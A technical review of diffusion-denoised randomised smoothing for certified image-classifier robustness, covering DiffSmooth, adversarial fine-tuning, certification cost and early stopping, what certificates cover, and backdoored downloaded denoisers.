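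Tuning the denoiser leaves the classifier unchanged for its other uses. However, the denoiser learns from the errors of one classifier, so part of the gain may not carry over to another. A defender who replaces the classifier should measure certified accuracy again before relying on the tuned denoiser.

### Adding noise back before classification

Classifiers trained on noisy images already exist for randomised smoothing, but Zhang and colleagues found that putting a denoiser in front of one lowers its certified accuracy. They fine-tuned BEiT, the large vision transformer that DDS uses on ImageNet, on noisy photographs. By itself it certified 51.8% of images at radius 1.0, but only 43.8% with the denoiser in front. The classifier learnt from noisy images and now receives smooth ones, which is the reverse of the original mismatch.

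DiffSmooth, their solution, puts some noise back. After denoising a noisy copy once, it adds $m$ independent draws of weaker noise to the result and averages the classifier's probabilities $F_c$ for each label $c$:

$$\text{label}=\arg\max_c\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_c(\hat x+\delta_i'),\qquad \delta_i'\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma'^2I),\quad \sigma'\le\sigma.$$

The label with the highest average counts as one vote. Zhang and colleagues call this local smoothing, and it normally uses 21 draws.

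Local smoothing works only after a denoiser. Applied directly to noisy photographs, local smoothing with additional noise of 0.25 cut the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at noise level 0.5 from 37.0% to 18.6% at radius 1.0. The full system sets the added noise 0.01 to 0.03 above the classifier's training level to compensate for blur. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by about two points.

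#### The rise from 36.0% to 53.0%

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is an increase in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. The 36.0% is for the noise-trained BEiT without a denoiser, at noise level 0.5. The same classifier reaches 38.4% when they choose the best noise level for this radius, which reduces the improvement to 14.6 points.

The systems also differ in how much computation they use. DiffSmooth denoises 10,000 copies of each photograph and classifies each copy 21 times, making 210,000 predictions compared with the baseline's 10,000. When Zhang and colleagues limited DiffSmooth to 10,000 predictions, its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was only about 40%.

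That drop is weak evidence about local smoothing itself. With five predictions per copy, staying within the limit meant reducing the number of copies to 2,000. By the formula for a unanimous vote, 2,000 draws at noise level 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.35. The 40% must therefore come from noise level 1.0, where even the full budget gives only 43.0%. At radius 1.0, which the smaller budget can still certify at noise level 0.5, the limit lowers the result by about three points, from 63.2% to 60.0%. The published figure for DDS is 54.3%, with five times as many denoised copies.

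Denoising takes most of the time, so it is fairer to compare results at equal numbers of denoised copies than at equal numbers of predictions. With ResNet-50, certification was only 38% slower with 21 predictions than with one.

The 53.0% certified accuracy uses added noise of 0.5, which gives 73.4% clean accuracy. Added noise of 0.25 is clearly the better choice, because it raises clean accuracy to 79.2% and lowers certified accuracy only to 52.8%, a difference of one photograph out of 500.

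DensePure reaches 67.0% at radius 1.0 and 54.6% at radius 1.5 without a noise-trained classifier, but it needs 400 denoiser evaluations per copy. DiffSmooth comes close with one evaluation per copy, although the two results may come from different samples of 500 photographs.

DiffSmooth mainly requires a classifier trained on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues used public classifiers for their ResNet-50 and ResNet-110 experiments, so they only had to train BEiT, which took 30 passes over ImageNet at each noise level. This training needs labelled images but no denoiser, so each pass takes much less compute than a pass of fine-tuning on denoised images.

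### Training on the worst noise

Ordinary fine-tuning uses random noise, so the classifier rarely sees the draws that mislead it most. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* searches for those draws and trains on them:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_\epsilon-\log f_\phi(\hat x(\epsilon))_y\Big].$$

Nobody can compute this supremum exactly, and its literal definition allows noise that forms an image of another class. The algorithm starts from a random noise sample, backpropagates the loss through the classifier and the denoiser, and changes every noise value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then denoises the new noisy image and trains the classifier on the result. The main experiments use one such step, with $\eta=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

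The paper presents this as protection against errors in the denoiser, but it is also a form of adversarial training. Changing the noise by $\Delta$ has the same effect as perturbing the input by $\sigma\Delta$:

$$x+\sigma(\epsilon+\Delta)=(x+\sigma\Delta)+\sigma\epsilon .$$

On CIFAR-10, one step of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 values perturbs the input by about 5.5σ in l2 norm. This is well beyond the 3.2σ that 10,000 draws can certify, although the perturbation only has to work against one draw of noise. If the method helps because of adversarial training, it should improve certified accuracy at larger radii and may reduce clean accuracy.

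The CIFAR-10 results mostly fit. They use a ResNet-110, 500 images and 10,000 draws:

| Noise level | Classifier training | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Clean images only | 78.4% | 45.2% | – |
| 0.25 | Fine-tuned, random noise | 79.0% | 57.0% | – |
| 0.25 | Fine-tuned, adversarial noise | 76.4% | 59.8% | – |
| 0.5 | Clean images only | 62.0% | 39.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.5 | Fine-tuned, random noise | 72.8% | 55.8% | 42.8% |
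| 0.5 | Fine-tuned, adversarial noise | 75.2% | 62.8% | 46.6% |
| 1.0 | Clean images only | 38.6% | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| 1.0 | Fine-tuned, random noise | 61.6% | 48.6% | 37.6% |
| 1.0 | Fine-tuned, adversarial noise | 60.0% | 49.0% | 42.2% |

Clean accuracy falls at noise levels 0.25 and 1.0 but rises at 0.5. Most of the improvement in certified accuracy comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which adds 19.8 points at noise level 0.5 and radius 1.0, while adversarial noise adds another 3.8. Carlini and colleagues gained only 10.3 points from ordinary fine-tuning at the same setting with their larger Wide-ResNet. How the classifier is fine-tuned may therefore matter more than whether the noise is random or adversarial.

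On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is 40% without fine-tuning, 49% after fine-tuning with random noise, and 56% after fine-tuning with adversarial noise. These figures come from 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the difference between the two kinds of noise is seven photographs.

The paper claims the best results to date on both datasets, but its comparison leaves out DiffSmooth and DensePure. With the same ResNet-110 and no extra data, DiffSmooth also certifies 62.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, but only 41.2% at radius 1.0, so adversarial noise seems to help at the larger radius.

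The paper's average certified radii are not comparable with those in other work. The paper reports an average of 1.367 for ImageNet at noise level 0.5. No image can have a radius above 1.60 at that noise level, and only 79% of images are classified correctly, so the average over all images cannot exceed 1.26. The reported averages are consistent with the accuracy figures only if they exclude misclassified images, which the paper's own definition counts as zero.

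### How much comes from the classifier and its data

DDS used much stronger classifiers than the defences it was first compared with. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments help to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the denoiser:

| System (ImageNet) | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, no denoiser | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DDS | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
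| BEiT trained on noise, no denoiser | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% |
| BEiT with DDS | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

With the same classifier, DDS and training on noise give similar results. Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT adds about 20 points to either method at radius 0.5. The last row comes from Carlini and colleagues' original experiment, which used a different sample of photographs and a higher classifier resolution, so small differences from the row above mean little.

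BEiT is larger than ResNet-50, has a different architecture and was trained on more images, so the table does not show how much of its advantage is due to data. A cleaner test trains the same architecture, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-10 with and without extra unlabelled images. Both versions use SmoothAdv, a method that combines noise with adversarial training. The extra images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.2% to 63.2% for the classifier alone, and from 62.8% to 65.6% inside DiffSmooth. At radius 1.5, DiffSmooth's certified accuracy fell slightly with the extra images, from 32.0% to 31.4%.

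Adapting the classifier can partly make up for a lack of extra training data. After fine-tuning, Carlini and colleagues' Wide-ResNet matches or beats the unadapted ViT at every certified radius, although neither it nor its denoiser was trained on any images outside CIFAR-10. The ViT still has higher clean accuracy, by 2.2 points before its own fine-tuning and 5.3 points after.

### What is left of the off-the-shelf advantage

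DDS matches a noise-trained BEiT without retraining the classifier or the purifier, and the defender can change the noise level or upgrade the classifier at any time. Retraining either part removes some of that freedom, but the certificate stays valid.

If a defender is willing to train, the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on noise, which needs no diffusion model. The denoiser's extra computation is then justified only if it improves accuracy. DiffSmooth does so on ImageNet, raising the noise-trained BEiT's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 51.8% to 63.2%.

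Some defenders can only send images to a commercial recognition service and read the labels it returns. They cannot fine-tune the service's classifier or pass gradients through it to tune a denoiser. They can use DDS unchanged, or tune the denoiser against a substitute classifier and then check whether the gain carries over to the service.

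## Counting and reducing the cost

The time to certify one image depends on the number of noisy copies and on how often the system runs each network:

$$\text{time}=n\,\big(K\,b\,t_{\text{den}}+q\,t_{\text{cls}}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of draws, $b$ the number of denoising steps, and $K$ the number of times the system runs the denoising for each draw. One evaluation of the diffusion model takes $t_{\text{den}}$. The system calls the classifier $q$ times per draw, and each call takes $t_{\text{cls}}$. In DDS, $K$, $b$ and $q$ are all 1. DiffSmooth normally has $q=21$, while DensePure has $K=40$, $b=10$ and $q=40$.

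### Published timings

Zhang and colleagues timed the denoiser and the classifier separately on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor. For 10,000 draws on ImageNet, denoising took 553 seconds and classifying with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. That is 55.3 milliseconds per draw for denoising and 1.1 for classifying. For 100,000 draws on CIFAR-10, denoising took 90 seconds and classifying with a ResNet-110 took about 7 seconds. With 21 classifier calls per draw on ImageNet, the formula gives a total of 784 seconds for 10,000 draws, and they measured 776.

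| System | GPU | Draws | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDS with ViT | A100 | 100,000 | 121 s |
| CIFAR-10, one denoising and one ResNet-110 call | RTX A6000 | 100,000 | 97 s |
| CIFAR-10, DiffSmooth with 21 calls | RTX A6000 | 100,000 | 240 s |
| ImageNet, smoothed ResNet-50 without a denoiser | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 110 s |
| ImageNet, one denoising and one ResNet-50 call | RTX A6000 | 10,000 | 564 s |
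| ImageNet, DiffSmooth with 21 calls | RTX A6000 | 10,000 | 776 s |

The row without a denoiser comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 also took 1.1 milliseconds per draw. Adding the diffusion model therefore makes ImageNet certification take about 50 times as long for the same number of draws. A faster classifier would hardly help, because denoising takes 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the denoiser is much smaller, so DiffSmooth's extra classifier calls make certification take 2.5 times as long.

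At 121 seconds per image, testing all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set takes two weeks on one A100, and testing them at three noise levels takes six weeks.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues give a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for each noisy copy, the 10,000 draws for one certificate would take 4.2 hours, and certifying their 1,000 photographs at one noise level would take 174 days on one GPU. If the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, each copy takes 47 milliseconds and a certificate takes 469 seconds. This is close to the 564 seconds on the A6000 with the same diffusion model, so the 1.5 seconds is almost certainly per batch. Certifying the 1,000 photographs then takes 5.4 days per noise level.

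### DensePure's 61 hours, or 52 minutes

On a single A6000, DensePure's 400 network evaluations per draw would take about 61 hours for one ImageNet certificate with 10,000 draws. Certifying the 500 ImageNet images that Xiao and colleagues tested requires two billion evaluations at each of three noise levels, which would take about ten years in total on the same GPU. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 draws, the same calculation gives ten hours per image.

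*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports a much shorter time for DensePure, at most 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with 10,000 draws on an A800, a variant of the A100. At the A100 speed of DDS, 52 minutes allows only about seven evaluations per draw. Even DensePure's reduced setting, with 10 repeats of two steps, would take 2.6 hours at that speed, so the timing must come from a much lighter setting, a much faster implementation, or both. Pairing the 52 minutes with DensePure's published accuracy, which used all 400 evaluations, would be a mistake until someone times the full setting.

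### Predicting, certifying and training

A system needs far fewer draws to return only a label than to certify a radius as well. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 took 0.15 seconds per label with 100 draws, compared with 110 seconds per certificate. Its accuracy was 65% with 100 draws and 67% in the certification runs. With a diffusion model in front of the classifier, 100 draws take about 5.6 seconds on an A6000.

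If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives it the same label under any smaller perturbation, whether or not anyone recalculates the radius. An application needs to certify each incoming image only if it uses the radius itself, for example to send images with a small radius to a person.

Even predicting a label requires a minimum number of copies, which is 11 at a failure probability of 0.001. Carlini and colleagues mention ten copies as an example of a small vote, but ten are too few even if the vote is unanimous, because two equally popular labels would produce a unanimous result with probability 0.002.

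Training is done only once, and DDS avoids it by using ready-made networks. If the defender fine-tunes the classifier on denoised photographs, one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 20 hours of denoising on an A6000. A service that labels millions of photographs will soon use far more GPU time than that on draws, so training that reduces the number of draws or the time per draw can easily save more GPU time than it takes.

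### How draws grow with the radius

With a unanimous vote and failure probability $\eta$, certifying a radius $r$ takes at least

$$n=\frac{\ln\eta}{\ln\Phi(r/\sigma)}$$

draws. For large radii this grows roughly like $e^{r^2/2\sigma^2}$. The times below assume $\eta=0.001$ and 56.4 milliseconds per draw, the A6000 speed for ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| Radius | Draws with a unanimous vote | Time on ImageNet |
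|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 2 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 17 seconds |
| 3σ | about 5,100 | 5 minutes |
| 3.5σ | about 29,700 | 28 minutes |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 3.4 hours |
| 5σ | about 24 million | 16 days |

Accepting a failure probability of 1% would save only a third of these draws. Raising the noise level saves far more. Certifying a radius of 1.0 takes at least 218,000 draws at noise level 0.25 but only 301 at 0.5, though the higher level somewhat reduces clean accuracy.

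More draws are also needed when more votes go to other classes. A radius of 2σ requires the winning class to have a true share above 97.7%. If 1% of the votes go elsewhere, about 1,200 draws are enough to prove this. If 2% do, it takes roughly 27,000, and above 2.3% no number of draws is enough. Most of the computation therefore goes to images where the winner's share is close to the required one.

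### Stopping early

The standard procedure uses the same number of draws for every image because it is designed to find the largest provable radius. If an application requires a specific radius, sampling can stop as soon as that radius is proved.

If the defender recalculates the ordinary bound after every draw and stops as soon as it supports a certificate, each check adds to the chance of a false one. Ten checks, each with a failure probability of 0.001, could produce false certificates up to 1% of the time. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) solves this by fixing the number of checks in advance. At each stage the system takes a fresh batch, much larger than the one before, and then certifies the radius, gives up or continues. With $s$ stages, each uses a failure probability of $\eta/s$, so the total is at most $\eta$. Giving up early can never produce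 a false certificate, so the defender can choose any rule for when to do it.

The correction makes little difference. With two stages instead of one, certifying a radius of 2σ by unanimous vote takes 331 draws rather than 301, and the largest radius that a final batch of 10,000 draws can certify drops from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

The published CIFAR-10 results for DDS with the ViT allow a rough estimate of the saving. Suppose the required radius is 0.5, the noise level is 0.25, and the stages have 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 draws:

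- About 45% of the images have a certified radius of at least 0.75. Almost all of these pass in the first stage, which allows eight dissenting votes.
- For another 23%, the correct label does not reach even radius 0.25. The system can drop most of these in the first stage too.
- At most about a third of the images go on to the second stage. Interpolating between the published radii suggests that only about 4% are close enough to 0.5 to need the third.

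The average is then around 8,000 draws instead of 100,000. This would reduce the time per image from two minutes to about ten seconds, and the time for the test set from two weeks to a little over a day. The proof is as strong as before, but an image that could have had a radius of 0.7 is certified only for 0.5.

Confidence sequences remove the fixed stages. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that are all correct at once with the stated probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses them to certify a preset radius. It compares the number of draws they take with the number an ideal method takes, averaging over 1,000 trials at each of 51 probabilities.

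A related test shows how continuous checking can be valid. Let $p_0=\Phi(r/\sigma)$ be the required share, and let $p_1$ be a higher share that the defender expects from an easy image. The score starts at 1, and each draw multiplies it by

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ for a vote for the candidate,}\qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ for any other vote.}$$

If the true share is $p_0$ or less, the expected score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches $1/\eta$ is at most $\eta$. The defender can therefore check after every draw and, for $\eta=0.001$, certify the image once the score reaches 1,000. For a radius of 2σ and $p_1=0.995$, certification takes 384 draws if the vote is unanimous, and each dissenting vote adds about 85. An image with 0.5% dissent takes about 670 draws on average, compared with the usual 10,000.

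A simpler alternative is to use the small batch that picks the candidate label to decide how many more draws each image gets. If the candidate gets only 60 of those 100 votes, the image has practically no chance of reaching 97.7%, and the system can skip it. If the vote is unanimous, a few hundred more draws may be enough. The usual bound holds without correction because the final count excludes the first batch.

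### Simply using fewer draws

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when DiffSmooth denoises fewer copies and classifies each one several times. The results below are for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained on noise, with the best noise level for each radius. The times for the three smaller budgets follow from the per-draw figures above:

| Denoised copies × classifier calls | Time | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
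|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 21 | 776 s | 66.2% | 57.8% | 44.2% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| 2,000 × 5 | 122 s | 65.4% | 54.8% | 42.4% | 30.2% | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 66 s | 65.8% | 55.2% | 42.4% | 30.6% | 27.6% | – |
| 500 × 20 | 39 s | 65.4% | 53.8% | 41.8% | 30.6% | 25.4% | – |

Using 500 copies instead of 10,000 cuts the time by 95%, but lowers certified accuracy by 4.0 points at radius 0.5 and 2.4 points at radius 1.0. The drop is larger at radius 1.5 because 500 copies at noise level 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.10, so the system has to switch to noise level 1.0. With 500 copies, it cannot certify anything at radius 2.5.

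On CIFAR-10, the strongest DiffSmooth classifier, trained with extra data, shows the same effect. With 5,000 denoised copies instead of 100,000, certified accuracy falls only from 65.6% to 64.8% at radius 0.5, but from 57.0% to 49.2% at radius 0.75. At noise level 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.75 takes about 5,100 unanimous votes, so 5,000 copies are slightly too few. A defender who uses fewer copies should check that the largest certifiable radius is not just below one that matters.

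The proof still holds with fewer draws, provided the defender fixes the number before counting the votes. More precise estimates of the vote share add little to the radius unless the vote is nearly unanimous.

### Reusing work after an update

A defender who saves the denoised images can certify a new classifier on them without repeating the denoising. On ImageNet, this reduces the time per certificate from 564 seconds to 11, but it requires about 1.5 gigabytes of storage per photograph for 10,000 denoised copies of 224 × 224 pixels. The new certificates are valid as long as nobody used those copies to train or select the new classifier, which may otherwise do well on them by chance.

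Reusing the certificate itself saves less. If the old and new systems disagree on at most a fraction $\zeta$ of noisy copies, the new system's winning share is at least $p_A-\zeta$. For an image with 9,900 of 10,000 votes at noise level 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9865. If the systems agree on all 1,000 fresh draws, $\zeta$ is at most 0.0069 and the new radius is 1.02. Certifying the new system from scratch with 1,000 draws and the same 99% vote would give a radius of 0.99, without combining two failure probabilities.

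### Cheaper network evaluations

The defender can also replace the denoiser with a smaller, distilled or lower-precision model. The proof still holds, but every image needs a new certificate because the system has changed. Distillation helps most when the original method uses many steps. If each evaluation took as long as it does for the CIFAR-10 denoiser above, EDM's 35-evaluation ODE sampler would take 53 minutes for 100,000 draws. The distilled consistency model would take about 90 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy. Distillation saves no evaluations for a defender who already uses one-shot denoising.

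Lowering the resolution reduces the time per evaluation. A convolutional network does about a sixteenth as much computation on a 64 × 64 image as on a 256 × 256 one. The certified radius then applies to the small image, but it can be converted to a radius for the original. Averaging blocks of $k\times k$ pixels divides the l2 norm of any perturbation by at least $k$, so a radius of $r$ on the small image guarantees a radius of at least $kr$ on the large one. Other ways of shrinking an image need their own conversion factor.

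The accuracy lost at low resolution can outweigh the saving. The fine-tuned consistency model for 64 × 64 ImageNet certified 21% of images at radius 0.25, which would correspond to radius 1.0 on 256 × 256 originals shrunk by averaging. DDS certified 54.3% at radius 1.0 on full-size photographs. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the 64 × 64 test used only 100 images and lower noise levels.

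### Replacing the draws with a surrogate

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the repeated runs on noisy images with a low-dimensional statistical model of the classifier's output. It reports 0.7 seconds per certificate on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 for standard sampling, and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, compared with over 120. The standard sampling times are close to those for smoothed classifiers without a diffusion model, so the saving may differ for a purifier.

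The same paper compares its Laplace-bridged method with another fast method, AS, which takes 0.4 and 6.2 seconds. AS first requires 180 to 190 hours to generate training targets for a surrogate model and up to 4,200 seconds to train it. If those hours apply to ImageNet, AS saves time over standard sampling after roughly 6,000 images, but over the Laplace-bridged method only after about 145,000.

Surrogates need more scrutiny than the other ways to reduce computation, because the usual bound applies to votes from the actual base classifier. If a faster surrogate supplies the probabilities instead, the certificate holds for the real system only if the proof also bounds the surrogate's error.

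### A budget for a two-second limit

Suppose a photo service has to answer within two seconds, using DDS for ImageNet classes. An A100 processes a batch of 32 noisy copies in 1.5 seconds, which leaves half a second for everything else. Several GPUs can share the draws for one photograph because the draws are independent:

| A100s per photograph | Draws in 1.5 s | Votes needed to return a label | Largest certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
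|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 26 | – |
| 8 | 256 | 155 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 566 | 1.23 |
| 313 | 10,016 | 5,174 | 1.60 |

The votes assume that only two labels receive any, and the radii set aside one batch of 32 to pick the candidate.

One GPU is enough for easy photographs. But if the correct label gets 75% of the votes and a single rival gets the rest, the system abstains 72% of the time with 32 draws and almost never with 256. Eight GPUs are therefore a sensible choice if abstentions must be rare. To handle one photograph per second, the service would need two such groups, or 16 GPUs.

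If the service also needs a live certificate at radius 0.5, eight GPUs can provide it only at noise level 0.5. At 0.25 it requires at least 301 draws, and only 224 remain after picking the candidate. At 0.5, those draws are enough even with about 19 dissenting votes. Interpolating the published DDS results suggests that about 63% of photographs would get a correct certificate, compared with 67.8% for 10,000 draws.

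A service that doesn't need live certificates should use noise level 0.25 for its labels, which raises clean accuracy by almost six points. It should certify a sample of photographs separately. One A100 can certify about 184 of them a day with 10,000 draws each, and more if it stops early at a fixed radius.

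## Checking what the certificate covers

A certificate consists of a label and a radius $R$. It guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier, which would count infinitely many votes, gives this label to every image within l2 distance $R$ of the certified image. The usual 99.9% confidence applies to the certificate as a whole, not to the share of perturbations it covers. If the certificate is true, no perturbation of l2 size up to $R$ changes the ideal classifier's label.

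The centre of the ball is the image the system received, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was shorter than $R$, the original photograph also lies inside the ball and gets the same label, so the attack did not change the result. The certificate gives no protection against longer alterations. An attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog may well get a large radius for "dog", so a large radius is not evidence that an image is genuine.

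### Failures inside the ball

A certified label can be wrong even though it stays constant within the certified radius. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 test at noise level 1.0, about one in seven of the labels that won a majority was wrong. The radius does not reveal these errors. How often certified labels are correct can be measured only on a labelled test set, and the estimate applies only to images similar to those in the set.

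An attacker can also force an abstention without leaving the ball. If abstentions go to a person, the attacker creates extra work but no wrong labels. If they go to the undefended classifier, the attacker can look for a perturbation that both makes the vote inconclusive and fools that classifier, so the combined system has no guarantee at the full radius. A designer who wants this fallback should use the smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear margin.

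The deployed system also differs from the ideal classifier because it counts a limited number of votes. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.5 at noise level 0.5, and an attacker perturbs it by 0.45. The guaranteed probability that a draw yields the label is then only $\Phi(0.1)$, or 54%. The ideal classifier still returns the label, but a system that takes a simple majority of 101 draws could return a different one up to 21% of the time. With ten thousand draws, such an error is practically impossible.

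The certificate also does not cover rounding errors, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds the sum of image and noise, so the noise is not exactly Gaussian, and the last digits of the result may carry a trace of the original image. Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to attack certified systems, including systems that use randomised smoothing. They knew of no certified system deployed at the time. As a remedy, they proposed interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range sure to contain the exact value, but they demonstrated it only for linear models and exact certificates.

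The evidence against smoothing is disputed. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports a failed attempt to reproduce Jin and colleagues' attack. According to that paper, they took the most frequent label in a limited number of draws as the smoothed classifier's answer, without computing a confidence interval. Near the edge of the ball, that vote can be wrong by chance even if the certificate is correct, as in the example above. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificates' permitted failure probability. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* still proposes a fix for rounding. For an ordinary trained network, sampling error and wrong labels look like much larger risks than rounding.

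### Converting between norms

For an image with $d$ values, the two norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A certificate of l2 radius $r$ therefore covers every l-infinity perturbation up to $r/\sqrt d$, while an l-infinity attack of size $\epsilon$ can reach an l2 norm of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. With pixels between 0 and 1, this gives:

| Colour image | Values | l-infinity size that l2 radius 0.5 covers | Typical l-infinity attack | Its largest l2 norm |
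|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

An 8-bit image file cannot represent a change as small as 0.33/255. In such a file, a radius of 0.5 covers a one-level change to any 16,256 values, or about 11% of the image.

A defender needs a certified radius of 6.1 to cover the whole 4/255 attack. With 10,000 draws, that requires a noise level of at least 1.9. DDS certifies only 13.1% of photographs at radius 3.0, so useful certified accuracy at 6.1 is not currently achievable. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.74 can barely be certified at noise level 0.5 with 100,000 draws, and only for images with a nearly unanimous vote.

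### Why certified and empirical tables rarely match

Most tables of certified accuracy use l2 radii, while most tables of accuracy under attack use l-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, neither the l2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the l-infinity budget of 8/255 contains the other. Changing a single pixel value by 0.4 stays inside the ball but is almost thirteen times the l-infinity budget, while changing every value by 8/255 stays within the budget but gives an l2 norm three and a half times the radius. If one system has 63% certified accuracy and another has 46% accuracy under attack, we can't rank them by these percentages because they cover different sets of perturbations.

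Even for the same norm, the results don't show whether DDS or DiffPure is more robust. For l2 perturbations of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DDS has a certified accuracy of 63.0%, and DiffPure's accuracy under attack was between 64.1% and 79.5%. The DDS figure is a lower bound, so its true accuracy at that radius could be anywhere from 63.0% to its clean accuracy of 88.1%. The DiffPure figures are upper bounds, so its true accuracy could be below 63%.

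A fair comparison needs both a certificate and an attack for each system. DiffPure meets the condition for a certificate, so an evaluator can certify a smoothed version of it at radius 0.5 by counting votes. The evaluator can also attack the DDS vote at the same radius. Each system then has a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy for the same classifier, test images and perturbations. If the ranges do not overlap, the ranking is settled, apart from sampling error.

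### Patches, rotations and other large changes

Many changes that leave a picture easy to recognise have a large l2 norm:

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | l2 norm |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| 0.01 added to every value, about 2.5 brightness levels | 3.9 |
| Shift by one pixel, if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05 | about 19 |
| A 50 × 50 patch that changes its values by 0.5 each | 43 |

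A small rotation has much the same effect as a shift that varies across the picture. The classifier may still handle such changes correctly, but an l2 certificate of 0.5 or 1.0 provides no evidence either way. The only evidence comes from tests, such as the one in which Nie and colleagues measured 55.0% accuracy for DiffPure against an attack that slightly bends CIFAR-10 images.

The smoothing theorem can cover some of these changes if the system randomises something other than pixels. For example, the system can brighten or darken each copy by a random Gaussian amount. Successive brightness changes add up to a single change, provided no pixel value is clipped, so the same half-space argument gives a range of brightness within which the label stays constant. Rotations are harder because rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels, so two successive rotations do not exactly equal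 a single combined one. A proof must therefore also bound the interpolation error. A diffusion denoiser is of little use in such a system because there is no pixel noise to remove.

### A denoiser from an untrusted source

Training a diffusion model is expensive, so most defenders download one. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the publisher is the attacker. Its altered diffusion models work normally on ordinary images but fail on images that carry a faint pattern known to the attacker. In a DiffPure-style defence on CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled 81.7% of patterned images, compared with 11.6% when the diffusion model was unaltered. The usual tests would not reveal the attack, because clean accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 89.0% and accuracy under ordinary PGD attacks from 86.3% to 84.5%.

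They then put the altered model into a smoothed classifier and certified 500 images at each setting:

| Denoiser (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary images, radius 0.5 | Patterned images, radius 0.5 | Ordinary images, radius 1.0 | Patterned images, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 61.4% | 59.8% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| Backdoored | 59.8% | 8.7% | 44.2% | 17.4% |

The drop from 59.8% to 8.7% is far too large to be chance, but the table has problems. Any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, so one system's accuracy cannot rise from 8.7% at the smaller radius to 17.4% at the larger. Li, Pang and colleagues suggest that a larger perturbation disrupts the pattern. That would make sense only if they used more noise for the larger radius, but they give a single noise level of 0.5. The model without the backdoor also scores 48.3% at radius 1.0, well above the 32.1% that DDS reached with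 a stronger classifier. They may have measured radii on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, and they state a failure probability of 0.5 where 0.001 is usual. The results show that a backdoor can sharply reduce certified accuracy, but the absolute figures cannot be compared with those in other papers.

The proof still holds with the backdoor, because it applies to any denoiser, even one that an attacker designed. But it guarantees only that the label stays constant within the radius, not that the label is correct, and the backdoor usually makes it wrong.

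The proof also limits what the backdoor can do. If a clean photograph has a certified radius of 1.5 and the backdoor's pattern changes it by 1.3 in l2 norm, the label cannot change, even though the attacker trained the denoiser. The backdoor works because its pattern usually exceeds the certified radius. Blending a pattern into a CIFAR-10 image at 6% strength, which was found to be a good compromise between effect and visibility, can change the image by up to 3.3 in l2 norm.

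All this assumes that the attacker controls only the denoiser's weights. Downloaded code that can read the original image or the noise could break the condition the proof depends on. A network trained maliciously could in principle also exploit the trace that rounding leaves in the noisy image, which an ordinary denoiser is not trained to detect. The defender should therefore write or review the code that adds noise and counts votes, and get the weights from their original publisher.

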